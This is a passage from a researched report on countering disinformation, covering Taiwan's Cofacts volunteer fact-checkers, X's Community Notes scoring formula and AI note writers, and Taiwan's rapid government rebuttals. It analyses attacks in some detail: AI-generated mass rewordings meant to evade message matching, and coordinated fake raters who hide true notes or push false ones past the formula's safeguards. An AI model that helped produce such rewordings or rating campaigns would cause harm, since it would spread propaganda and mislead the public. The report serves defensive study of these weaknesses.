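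Cofacts keeps its distance from the government and, as of 2022, had taken no money from the big platforms. However, LINE gives it a free premium account, which is a substantial gift. The company has no say over what volunteers write, but it could withdraw the features that deliver their replies. Certification by the International Fact-Checking Network, a body for professional fact-checkers, would give Cofacts access to more funding, but the network's model is designed for paid journalists. MyGoPen, another Taiwanese service that began with volunteers, turned professional, becoming a company in 2019 and gaining certification a year later.

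Part-time maintenance can leave faults unnoticed. A chat log from g0v (2026) shows that Cofacts stopped transcribing images and videos in early January 2026 because a developer had accidentally changed some variable names while copying a settings file. Without transcripts, the chatbot probably couldn't match images or videos to earlier ones. The developer spotted the problem on 18 January, fixed it within the hour, and later planned to go back over the missed images, some of which were about tariffs. A campaign of screenshots during those two weeks would have met very little resistance.

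### What language models do for the volunteers

Cofacts developers Johnson and Su write in *Open-Source Practices Against Information Manipulation* (2026) that generative AI has made fact-checking exceptionally difficult. The same hoax often appears as text, then as a screenshot, then as a video. They also describe a fear of making mistakes that has little to do with technology. At their workshops, people who worry about disinformation are so afraid of getting something wrong that they freeze, doubt themselves and soon burn out. Johnson and Su want AI to help these volunteers without replacing them.

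Cofacts already shows an automatic AI analysis, labelled as preliminary, for messages that no volunteer has answered. The results can be poor. In one request from late 2025, a user sent in a link and asked whether it was true. The analysis described the dates and view counts on the linked page and advised caution about the message's credibility, but missed the claim the user wanted checked.

Cofacts's newer tool, Cofacts.ai, is a chat assistant that researches a claim, checks sources and helps a volunteer write the reply. This is a more useful role for the model because the bottleneck is the time and confidence of about a dozen people. If the assistant cut the work on a reply from an hour to fifteen minutes, the same volunteers could write four times as many. They would still have to read the sources, though. If tired volunteers approved the assistant's drafts without checking them, Cofacts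 would be publishing AI answers under the reputation of a human project.

### The Cornell evaluation

In 2023, Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman of Cornell University compared Cofacts posts with professional fact-checking articles on variety, velocity, veracity and viability. Cofacts often responded to queries faster than the professionals and handled a different range of issues, according to ATS's *Misinformation Meets Its Match*.

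The difference in variety helps Taiwan, since volunteers and professionals cover more topics together than either group does alone. This is probably because volunteers answer what people forward to them, while newsrooms choose what seems worth an article.

Volunteers were faster than professionals partly because they reused professional fact-checks. Lee told Stempeck that a professional check takes between three hours and three days, whereas Cofacts tries to stay minutes or even seconds behind a rumour. A volunteer who finds a finished article about the port can reply in minutes, but only because a journalist has already called the harbour. When a rumour is new, there is no article to link to, and the volunteer loses much of this speed advantage. Closing the professional newsrooms would therefore slow the volunteers down too.

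Those newsrooms are small. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2025 in Review* (2026) reports more than 540 fact-checks for the year, or about ten a week from one of the country's main professional teams. At least one newsroom has asked whether it could send Cofacts all the disinformation it receives. Volunteers sometimes check the professionals' work. In January 2026 a member of the Cofacts chat channel queried a MyGoPen article that said 359 clinics accepted a Taichung discount card for older people. The city's health bureau listed only 91 with a subsidy. The member had a response by the following afternoon.

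Zhao and Naaman compare what fact-checkers produce, which is the lowest rung of the ladder of outcomes. Their comparison of posts with articles cannot show whether readers stopped believing the rumour. Bateman and Jackson found that fact-checks generally correct specific false beliefs, which is a reason to expect some effect. But people who forward a message to Cofacts already doubt it, and some would have rejected it anyway, so a count of satisfied users would exaggerate the benefit. To measure the effect, Cofacts could have its chatbot ask users how likely a story seems before and after showing them the reply, and put the same questions to people whose messages have no reply yet.

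### What rewording does to the workload

Cofacts saves effort only when the chatbot recognises a message it has seen before. AI makes it easy to send the same claim in different words, and operators have begun to use it for rewriting. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm that briefly included a line from an AI prompt. The prompt called for a rewrite for Taiwanese readers, in the traditional characters that Taiwan uses, in no more than 500 words and with the history kept accurate. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but a research team under the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history. The prompt is evidence of only one rewrite, but producing a thousand would take little extra effort.

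Suppose an attacker sends out 1,000 rewordings of the port rumour in a week, LINE users forward every one to the chatbot, and a volunteer has already answered the original. If the chatbot matches 95% of the rewordings to the existing reply, the other 50 enter the database as new items. If it matches only 70%, 300 do. Volunteers see only the unmatched messages, so this fall of 25 percentage points in the match rate gives them six times as much work. These match rates are illustrative, not measured.

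By comparison, Chen's 12 active volunteers would produce 84 replies a week if each wrote one fact-check a day, as Lee says a volunteer might.

| Illustrative case | New items from the attack | All new items that week | Time for 12 volunteers to answer the attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 250 | None |
| 95% of rewordings matched | 50 | 300 | About 4 days |
| 70% of rewordings matched | 300 | 550 | 25 days |

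Even in a quiet week, Cofacts receives 250 new messages and its volunteers write only 84 replies, although some of the messages are advertisements or tests that need no answer. The volunteers could handle 50 extra items by neglecting other rumours for a few days. Handling 300 would take them more than three weeks, and the petrol queues would have formed long before they finished.

The real burden could be lighter. Many of the 300 would resemble one another, so each new reply would help the chatbot catch others, and a volunteer who recognised the rumour could reuse the old answer. LINE users also wouldn't forward every version. But an attacker who can make 1,000 versions can make 10,000 for little more money, and even a 95% match rate would then leave 500 unmatched.

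Rewording also makes it harder for volunteers to set priorities. Cofacts directs them to messages with several reports and warns that a message with only one may be a user's test, which they can mark as invalid. This is sensible when copies are identical, but if 300 people each forward a different version, volunteers see 300 messages with one report each, and a widespread rumour looks like many minor ones.

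### Matching by meaning

How many reworded messages the software misses depends on how it compares them. The older method compares the text itself. Auntie Meiyu, a chatbot that uses the Cofacts database, answers only if a stored message is about 80% alike, according to Lin, a Cofacts contributor. This works for a message that has lost a line or gained some emojis. But text comparison has also missed matches that were much easier to find than AI rewordings. In an undated bug report on GitHub, a site where developers share code, a user listed closely similar Cofacts messages that the system had not linked, some containing the same web addresses.

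An AI can reword a message so that it is far harder to match by its text. "Has anyone else heard that the container ships are avoiding Keelung? I need diesel for the weekend" makes much the same claim as the cousin's message but shares hardly any words with it.

Meaning-based matching deals with this by using a language model to turn each message into a sentence vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then finds the stored message whose list is closest to the new one's, and counts it as a match if the distance is small enough. *How Machine Learning helps LINE Fact Checker* (Horng, 2019) explains how LINE built this into its own fact-checking service, which passes on answers from Cofacts and professional fact-checkers. Its example is a false report that Captain America and Captain Marvel had married in Las Vegas. The system should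 recognise a message about the couple hosting a wedding there, but reject one in which Iron Man marries Black Widow in Los Angeles, despite the similar sentence structure. About 20% of user queries contained only part of the original message, so LINE added a separate method for short texts that looks for fragments and tolerates small differences.

If meaning-based matching raised the match rate from 70% to 95%, the attack would leave 50 new items instead of 300, and the volunteers could probably cope. No other improvement to Cofacts would save its few volunteers as much work. Johnson has been adding this kind of search to the system.

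Matching messages by meaning also introduces a new kind of error. If developers loosen the limit on how similar two messages must be, the system catches more rewordings but also more messages that merely resemble the original. A language model would score "Keelung harbour has closed" and "Kaohsiung harbour has closed" as almost the same, though in a crisis one could be false and the other true. A wrong match would send a false reassurance to everyone who asked, without a volunteer seeing it. Stored replies can also go out of date. A correction written on Monday saying that the port is open does harm on Thursday if the port has since closed.

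Better matching won't help when the attacker changes the story instead of the wording. The docker's complaint and the tale of the missing parcel make different claims, so the software should keep them separate, and volunteers would have to research each one.

### Lies that nobody forwards

Even with perfect matching and unlimited volunteers, Cofacts would miss a message that no recipient sends in. Mass rumours rarely go unreported, because among thousands of readers somebody is usually suspicious. Personalised messages lack that protection because each one reaches far fewer people.

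Suppose, again for illustration, that one reader in 10,000 forwards a false message to Cofacts. If 100,000 people read the same rumour, ten of them forward it, a volunteer answers it once, and the reply is there for any of the 100,000 who ask later. If an attacker instead sends each of them a different message, Cofacts still receives ten forwards, but each needs its own reply, which helps only the person who asked, and the other 99,990 messages go unanswered. People would probably forward tailored messages even less often, since a message that fits what they already fear gives them less reason to doubt it. The experiments on personalisation suggest that tailoring adds little persuasive power, but it would still help an attacker by keeping the messages out of the database.

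Forwarding a personal message can also expose the sender's private information. A conscript's mother who receives a warning about her son's base would have to put it in a public database to have it checked, perhaps with the name of his unit. Many people would rather ask a relative or not ask anyone.

Cofacts is even less suited to long conversations. A user has no single message to forward if a persona has spent three weeks befriending her. She could send in the most alarming line, but a volunteer would see it without the exchanges that made it convincing, and could refute it without addressing the rest. A conversation with one person also doesn't qualify as a valid request, which Cofacts defines as a message that people are passing between LINE chats.

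## Community Notes: crowd fact-checking with AI writers

Cofacts can correct a rumour only for people who ask about it. Community Notes, X's volunteer system, puts a correction directly under the false post, where everyone who opens the post later will see it. X started it as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021 and rolled it out to the public in October 2022. Contributors write short notes with links to sources, other contributors rate the notes, and a formula determines which ones everybody sees. AI programs have also written notes since 2025 and now produce about half of them.

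### How X decides which notes to show

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp, or whoever controlled the most accounts, publish what it liked. X instead looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. A contributor rates a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The formula, which Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out in full, predicts each rating from four parts:

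Predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean is the average rating across all notes and raters, and leniency is how much more generously than average a person rates. The software estimates every value in the formula from the ratings alone, choosing the values that come closest to reproducing them, so people who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoints. X doesn't label anyone as left or right, but in practice the viewpoint scale mostly tracks political orientation. If a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint are on the same side of zero, the product of the two is positive, and the formula attributes that much of the rater's approval to shared politics. Only the approval that leniency and politics cannot explain counts towards the note's helpfulness.

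According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X's main test for publishing a note requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also meet other conditions, such as a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side. Since late 2025, a second scoring model has been able to publish some notes with fewer ratings. If raters reach no verdict, a note keeps the label "needs more ratings". X locks every note's status after two weeks.

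The formula also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works as though every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness.

Suppose, for example, that the overall mean is 0.3, every rater has average leniency, and left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −0.8 and right-wing raters +0.8. Three notes each receive 20 ratings.

| Ratings | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Result |
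|---|---|---|---|
| 10 left-wing raters choose "helpful", 10 right-wing raters choose "not helpful" | 0.14 | −0.55 | Hidden |
| 20 left-wing raters choose "helpful", no right-wing raters take part | 0.15 | −0.60 | Hidden |
| 10 left-wing and 10 right-wing raters all choose "helpful" | 0.48 | 0 | Shown |

In the last row, every rating is 0.7 above the mean, and politics cannot explain why both sides approve. The nine imaginary ratings reduce 0.7 to 0.7 × 20/29, or 0.48, which is enough. In the first row, the left's ratings are 0.7 above the mean and the right's are 0.3 below it, so the average is 0.2, which the same reduction lowers to 0.14. In the middle row, 20 unanimous supporters from one side do hardly any better than an even split, because the formula penalises large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values and so attributes one-sided support to politics where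 possible.

The score also depends on the number of ratings. If only five people from each side had approved the third note, its score would have been 0.7 × 10/19, or 0.37, and X would have kept it hidden.

Nothing in the formula checks facts. X relies on the idea that a note which political opponents both find helpful is probably accurate.

### Accuracy and effect on sharing

Crowd fact-checking has performed well where researchers have tested it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the system at X, cites a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Vaccine claims are relatively easy to check, though, because published medical evidence settles many of them. A volunteer checking a rumour about Chinese ships near Taiwan has much less evidence to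 use.

Notes also change what people do, the fourth rung of the ladder of outcomes. In an early randomised test by X, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the misleading posts. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on posts' overall engagement and spread. They tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note, and X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of those, the researchers combined several posts without a displayed note into an artificial comparison post that had spread at the same pace until the note appeared. After the notes appeared, the posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes and 13.5% fewer views than the comparison posts.

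Over the posts' full lifespan, the reductions were much smaller, at 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views, because most of the spread had already happened. Dividing 11.6 by 46.1 shows that about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared, and the same calculation for views gives about 41%. Laprevotte puts the share of engagement before the note at roughly 80%, which fits the reposts but looks too high for views.

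*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect in 237,677 posts. Displaying a note reduced later reposts by 62.0% on average. The reduction was 68% when the note appeared four to eight hours after the post, and 46% when it appeared after 20 to 24 hours. Users also deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note, compared with 9.8% of other posts. But the median note took 18.1 hours to appear, while an average post had collected half of its reposts in about six hours.

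Most posts with proposed notes never display one. Laprevotte cites research in which the share was 91%, and figures for 2021 to 2025 in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) work out to about 86%. Some notes are rightly hidden because they are wrong or because the post was a joke. However, Truong and colleagues also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

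Because notes appear late and few are displayed, they have little effect on the platform as a whole. If 9% of posts display a note, and the note removes 11.6% of their lifetime reposts, total reposts fall by about 1%. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because posts with displayed notes tend to be more popular. The small overall effect helps explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant drop in engagement with misleading posts after X expanded the system, even though a note clearly slows the spread of the post it is attached to.

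Volunteers notice when their notes disappear, and newer writers are less likely to stay. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024.

### Meta's switch from professionals to volunteers

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced in January 2025 that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States. It began testing crowd notes there that March, using X's published formula. Truong and colleagues report that 70,000 contributors had produced about 15,000 notes by July 2025, and that Meta published only around 6% of them, or about 900 notes in four months across the three networks. Contributors also could not change or remove their ratings, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*, so a rater who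 later learned that a note was wrong could not withdraw support.

Whether Meta extends the change matters to countries outside the United States. According to Laprevotte, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation policies, concluded in a March 2026 assessment that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

Research does not show that either professional or community fact-checking is clearly better. In *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies published between 2022 and 2025 and judged each approach on trust, scalability and impact. People tended to trust professionals more, but professionals were slow and could not cover much. Volunteers covered far more and worked faster, yet their corrections often stayed hidden or came late. Impact was moderate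 for both, and the only study that directly compared how much they reduced misinformation found no significant difference.

The review's ratings are judgements that three researchers reached by discussion, not measurements on a common scale. More than half of the 21 studies were North American, and 13 were about Community Notes or Birdwatch, so the studies offer limited guidance for Taiwan or Latvia.

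Brandtzaeg and colleagues recommend combining volunteers and professionals, with volunteers finding and annotating most posts and professionals checking the ones that matter most. The two groups already depend on each other. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes on false claims that fact-checkers have already documented are especially likely to link to the fact-checkers' work. As with Cofacts, a platform that replaces professionals with volunteers may remove the volunteers' best source.

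### AI writers and the shortage of ratings

Software is an obvious remedy if volunteers write too few notes too late. X began allowing AI writers in July 2025, according to Laprevotte, and admitted the first on 2 September, according to Miller and colleagues. Outside developers can run an AI writer, but to qualify it must first draft 50 test notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must pass an automatic check that they address the claim without adding opinion. X then sets each writer's daily limit, up to 500 notes, according to how often raters approve its notes. Each note is labelled as AI-written and goes through the same human rating as any other.

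*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) cites a count by the publication Indicator, which found that eight bots were writing half of all notes by May 2026. Miller and colleagues report that one of them, X's own Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed in June 2026. Community Writer is built mainly on the Grok models of X's parent company. It used only 22% of the available ratings, partly because it deletes its notes when the first few ratings look bad. The number of notes X displays each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

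AI has added coverage more than it has displaced human writers. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human-written note and 30% had no AI-written note. Human writers still did well on fast-moving events and subjects that need local knowledge, both of which are common in information operations.

X lets users decide which notes appear, but the company whose software writes half of them still has a great deal of influence. If the Grok models get something wrong about Taiwanese politics, half of the displayed notes on it could repeat the error. The developers also train the Community Writer on what raters liked in the past, so a plausible error that both sides accepted would count as a success, and future versions would learn from it.

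### Are AI notes any good?

Li and Bakker tested this with their own AI writer, which ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and a second decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The second model wrote no note for 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 7% because there wasn't enough evidence. Li and Bakker compared the writer's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

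X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, but its formula marks down notes with few ratings, however good they are. The AI could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

Li and Bakker therefore looked at individual ratings. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning raters favoured them by a similar amount. Among right-leaning raters the difference was only about 0.01. When the researchers recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes still scored higher, but by only 0.02. The share of notes that would have passed X's threshold did not differ significantly between AI and human notes.

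Raters credited the AI's notes with good sources and neutral language more often than human notes. They also more often thought its notes unnecessary (37% of critical ratings, compared with 26% for human notes), frequently because the AI had corrected a joke. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated images and video, where reading more web pages may not reveal a fake. It had no specialised detection tools, so an AI writer with them might do better against deepfakes.

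These results measure approval, and raters can approve of a note that is wrong. Raters called AI and human notes incorrect at about the same rate, which is mildly reassuring, but Li and Bakker did not have experts check the notes.

X has also tried having people improve AI drafts. In collaborative notes, which it introduced in February 2026, Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written up to early May. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised its sources, the highest rate for any type of suggestion. It adopted 1% of those that expressed a value judgement and 4% of those that objected to AI writing notes at all. Revision improved the notes, especially when a contributor challenged the draft's main claim. Suggestions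 from people with extreme political viewpoints were associated with smaller improvements.

Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes appeared under a post, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. This is probably because every revision counts as a new note and has to collect ratings from the beginning. Only 41% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second, and the median collaborative note had five raters. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward, which might get many of these notes shown without any change to their wording. That would be worthwhile because 76.5% of the posts involved had no other note.

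So ratings are scarcer than notes. Miller and colleagues say a note effectively needs ten ratings before X will display it, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. Suppose an attacker publishes the port rumour in 1,000 wordings. Two AI writers with full quotas could answer all of them in a day, but people would have to supply at least 10,000 ratings before all the answers appeared. Many of the posts would never get an answer, because AI writers see only posts that users have questioned in some way, and the Community Writer skips those with too few views to attract raters. An attacker can keep each post's views that low by spreading the story over many small accounts.

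### Publishing by precedent

X could also require fewer ratings before it displays a note. Laprevotte found 152,749 older notes that were rated well enough to be displayed but had too few ratings, and 44% of them received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

Laprevotte's alternative compares each note with X's own past decisions on eight measures. These are the support, the opposition, the number of ratings and the number of ratings from strong partisans, each counted separately for the two sides of the political scale. X would publish a new note if it did at least as well on all eight as five notes that X had already published. X would hold the note back if some rejected note had done at least as well on all eight, or if one additional strongly negative rating would undo the result. The earlier notes can be on any topic, because the rule compares only the ratings.

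Laprevotte ran this rule on the public records of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. X published 91,670 of them. The rule would have published 105,019, including 35,945 that X had left hidden. People whom X had asked at random to rate notes found 85.8% of these additions helpful, compared with 86.5% of the notes that only X published and 90.8% of all the notes X published. About a third of the additions that the rule made early would have failed it once more ratings arrived.

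Where both methods published a note, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, a modest gain when notes take around a day. The larger benefit is that using both methods together would display 39% more notes. Nobody has tried the rule on the live platform, where displaying a note earlier would itself attract new ratings.

### Fake raters

A state-backed attacker could try to get a false note published or a true one hidden. Publishing a false note is meant to be hard because raters on both sides must approve it. But the system estimates a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and an organised group can give its accounts different rating histories. Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford University and X, simulated this on historical data and found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores over the core formula's threshold.

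X has since added a safeguard that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and blocks the note if this score differs too much from the original. Attackers cannot choose which notes X asks them to rate, so they would need far more accounts. X also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes. The simulation left out these defences, so the 10.7% figure overstates what an attacker could do today.

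Hiding a true note is probably more useful to a propagandist, who mainly needs to keep a correction off a false post for a few hours. It also looks easier, because X's new safeguard stops suspicious notes from appearing but does not restore good notes that fake raters have voted down. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated data with 10,750 raters, some of whom deliberately marked down helpful notes. X's filter for unreliable raters removed most of these bad raters while they were few. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they had shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer detected them, and the system published no helpful notes.

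That result depends on simulated raters and leaves out some of X's protections, but organised voting already happens. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, whose owner had posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A note correcting it appeared within about three hours. The owner asked subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later it stopped being shown. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused this, since notes also stop being shown for ordinary reasons.

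Small countries are more exposed. X has about 1.5 million raters worldwide, so an attacker would need around 200,000 accounts to make up 12% of them. If only 1,000 people rated notes in a particular language, 136 fake accounts would be enough. The 1,000 is hypothetical, but Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted tens of thousands of fake accounts in 2025. Each rater needs a verified phone number, which raises the cost of an attack, but a government could still afford it.

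Displaying notes on less evidence would make it harder for attackers to hide notes but easier for them to get notes published. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could hide 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's current formula, but only 5.6% under the precedent rule. Five accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published under the precedent rule, compared with 4.0% at present. A false note under a true post would carry the system's authority, so X would have to weigh faster corrections against a greater risk of publishing propaganda.

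### Divided countries

Honest raters can also keep a true note hidden if the country is divided over its subject. In the worked example, the note that the left liked and the right rejected could have been accurate. If ten people on each side rated it and everyone on the left called it helpful, eight on the right would have to agree before X showed it. With 100 on each side, 44 on the right would be enough. The required share falls as ratings increase, but a large minority of the opposing side still has to agree.

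Many factual notes can meet that condition. Supporters of both main Taiwanese parties want to know whether they need to queue for petrol, and neither side has a reason to object to a note linking to the harbour's shipping schedule. A note about whether the United States would defend Taiwan is much less likely to pass, even if it is entirely true. Community Notes is therefore weakest on the divisive subjects that state-backed operations tend to focus on.

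Polarisation can also let bad notes through. When Truong and colleagues simulated notes with strongly opposed viewpoints, almost 80% of the notes the formula published were unhelpful. Real notes may be less extreme, and X's additional checks would catch some errors.

X places every rater on a single scale, which poses a further risk for Taiwan. Selvam and colleagues explain that one dimension works because it captures the main political disagreement, and that adding more could lead the formula to treat differences in tone or humour as political divides. But Taiwan's main divide is over relations with China, which does not match left and right in the United States. If the scale failed to separate Taiwan's two camps, the formula could mistake agreement within one camp for agreement between opponents. Nobody appears to have tested this with Taiwanese raters, though researchers could, because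 X publishes the data.

### Messages that are never public

Community Notes works only on public posts, so it cannot address messages in LINE groups, private messages on X, or any conversation with a persona or a chatbot. AI writers do not change this, because they find posts through users' public activity.

A displayed note can still reach a private chat indirectly. Someone who doubts a forwarded screenshot may look up the original post and find the correction, or a Cofacts volunteer may use the note's sources in a reply. This works only if the claim has also been posted publicly and somebody looks for it. A developer could build a chatbot that searches for relevant notes, but X releases its notes data with a 48-hour delay. By then, people who believed the port rumour would already have emptied the petrol stations.

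## Taiwan's two-hour government rebuttals

A ministry can answer a rumour without waiting for volunteers to find it or for raters to agree. If people are saying Taiwan's ports have closed, the transport ministry can call the harbours and publish a reply under its own name. Since 2019 the government has tried to do this within an hour or two, and to make its replies funny enough that people forward them. Officials call this "humor over rumor". It has won praise abroad, but there is very little evidence on whether it changes what people believe.

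### The 2-2-2 rule

Kao reports that Taiwanese agencies used to take six or seven hours to approve and release a reply, and that the public disliked the resulting long, obscure press releases. In late 2018 a team under the minister Lo Ping-cheng began to speed up the process. According to Yu, Premier Su Tseng-chang proposed the "2-2-2" rule in July 2019. Under the rule, a reply should have a title of at most 20 characters, a text of at most 200 characters (equivalent to about 130 English words) and two images, and it should come out within an hour.

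Officials have described the rule in different ways. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, described it as two pictures with fewer than 200 characters each, published within two hours, so one of the twos is a deadline. On another occasion Tang gave ministries one hour at most, with no exceptions. The interior ministry asks for 30 minutes where possible, according to Kao, while the education ministry's instructions to its staff repeat the limits on title, text and images but set no deadline. Asia Society's *As Taiwan's First Digital Minister* reports Tang's claim that replies took 16 minutes on average and never more than two hours. None of these accounts includes a log of response times.

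Cutting several hours of approvals could help more than writing a better rebuttal, because a growing rumour can reach many more people every hour. Suppose that 100 people have read the port rumour by noon and that the number doubles every half hour. By one o'clock 400 people have read it, and by two o'clock 1,600. By half past six, when an agency under the old procedure would have replied, more than 800,000 have read it, though a real rumour would probably slow down before then.

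### How a ministry writes a reply

Staff in each agency, whom Kao calls community editors, watch what people are discussing online. Agencies also buy monitoring services from commercial firms, according to Yu, and Tang describes a dashboard of suspicious messages that the public had reported. A network of the agencies' spokespersons decides which agency should answer. A disputed claim that circulates widely is enough to trigger a reply, and the government does not have to show that anyone lied. A criminal investigation, by contrast, requires malice, falsehood and harm.

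The editors draft the reply, often following instructions the spokesperson gave in advance, and the spokesperson approves it. Most spokespersons are deputy ministers or heads of agencies, so they know the policy and can commit the agency to a position. The one-hour target would be unrealistic without this short chain of approval.

The education ministry tells its writers to put the main point first, to write as if talking to a good friend, and to make only one point at a time, because people remember less when there is more to take in. It also points them to free photo libraries and PowerPoint templates. Other replies have been more ambitious. In a 2019 interview quoted by Rappler, Tang's examples included short films, a minister's livestream and the president appearing on a stand-up comedy show. In February 2020 the health ministry began using a Shiba Inu called Zong-chai in its posts.

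Tang favours humour because someone who reads a rumour and a funny reply on the same day will supposedly wake up associating the subject with amusement instead of outrage. Tang also advises against telling believers that they are wrong, which Taiwanese call "slapping the face", arguing that it strengthens their belief. That looks overstated, since Bateman and Jackson's review found that fact-checks can correct specific false beliefs. But a reply that insults nobody is easier to send to an older relative in a family chat.

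Tang argues that a reply within an hour works like prebunking because it reaches most people before the rumour does, while a reply after 24 hours doesn't work. The first claim is plausible if the reply does travel faster than the rumour. The second is overstated, because late corrections can still change beliefs, even if they come too late to stop people queuing for petrol.

Agencies publish replies on their websites and social media pages, and Tang says that four or five independent fact-checking groups give them fair coverage. LINE's own fact-checking service also works with the cabinet (the Executive Yuan), so people in private chats can get an official answer if they ask for it. Members of the public also share corrections. *2022年假訊息大調查* ("2022 survey of false information"; Hung, Chang and Hsieh, 2022) found that 40% of 2,416 respondents had shared a post correcting false news in the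 past year, though the posts could have come from fact-checkers as well as ministries.

### The toilet-paper rumour of February 2020

Tang has illustrated the method with a toilet-paper rumour from the first weeks of COVID-19. News reports date most of the events to the day, but not to the hour.

Shoppers already had reason to be nervous. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, a supermarket chain set off a buying spree in February 2018 by announcing a 30% rise in toilet-paper prices that it could not substantiate. On 6 February 2020, the government began rationing surgical masks to two per person a week, and many pharmacies sold out within half an hour of opening (Taiwan English News, *Wuhan virus panic threatens to spark toilet paper crisis 2.0*, 2020).

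Around that time, a woman surnamed Liao wrote in a LINE group that toilet paper, sanitary towels and kitchen roll would run short because mask makers were using up the raw materials. Two other women copied the message to Facebook. On Friday 7 February the government replied that masks and toilet paper use different materials and that supplies were abundant (Everington, 2020, *Rumors over face mask shortage spark run on toilet paper in Taiwan*). Premier Su posted a picture of himself wiggling his bottom, with the message "We only have one pair of buttocks each", Taiwan News reports. Police questioned the three women on Sunday and held a press conference about it on Monday (Huang and Yeh, 2020, *Three questioned for spreading toilet-paper shortage rumor*).

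These accounts do not record when Liao posted, when an official first noticed the rumour or when Su's picture appeared, so the case does not establish that the government replied within two hours, let alone one hour. The Taiwan News account of Tang's version even dates the rumour to May.

A shopper who knows there is plenty of toilet paper may still buy extra if she expects her neighbours to empty the shelves. Su's joke made hoarding look silly, which may have addressed that fear more directly than the statement about materials did.

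But nobody has shown that the joke ended the panic. Buying could also have slowed because shops restocked or because households had no room to store more. Whatever effect the joke had did not last. Shoppers rushed to buy toilet paper again during another outbreak in 2021, although the economics ministry found that paper mills had enough pulp for one to two months.

A small change to a rumour can also easily make a rebuttal irrelevant. A related rumour was a warning that sanitary towels and nappies use the same non-woven fabric as masks, so the government's point about different materials would not have answered it. A Cofacts volunteer replied instead that supplies were sufficient, citing a news report that a fabric maker had ordered enough material to last until June.

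Police suspected the three women of hoping to profit from the rumour because they sold paper goods, the Taipei Times reported. Liao said she had read about the mask shortage and believed that paper products would be next. If so, her message was a mistake, not disinformation. None of these accounts links the rumour to China. The case is thus evidence about rebutting a domestic rumour with a simple factual answer, which is easier than rebutting most state-backed operations.

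### What has been measured

The clearest figures are for output, the most basic measure. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, counted 256 policy notices and corrections that the Executive Yuan issued between December 2020 and December 2021, or about 20 a month. In June 2021 alone, the authorities recorded 1,864 reports of suspected false information. Many reports may have concerned the same rumour, and ministries also published their own replies, but the Executive Yuan clearly answered only some of them.

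Kao says compliance with the 2-2-2 rule was one of the government's most important indicators of success. Compliance measures whether staff wrote a short text and attached two pictures, but not whether anyone believed the rebuttals.

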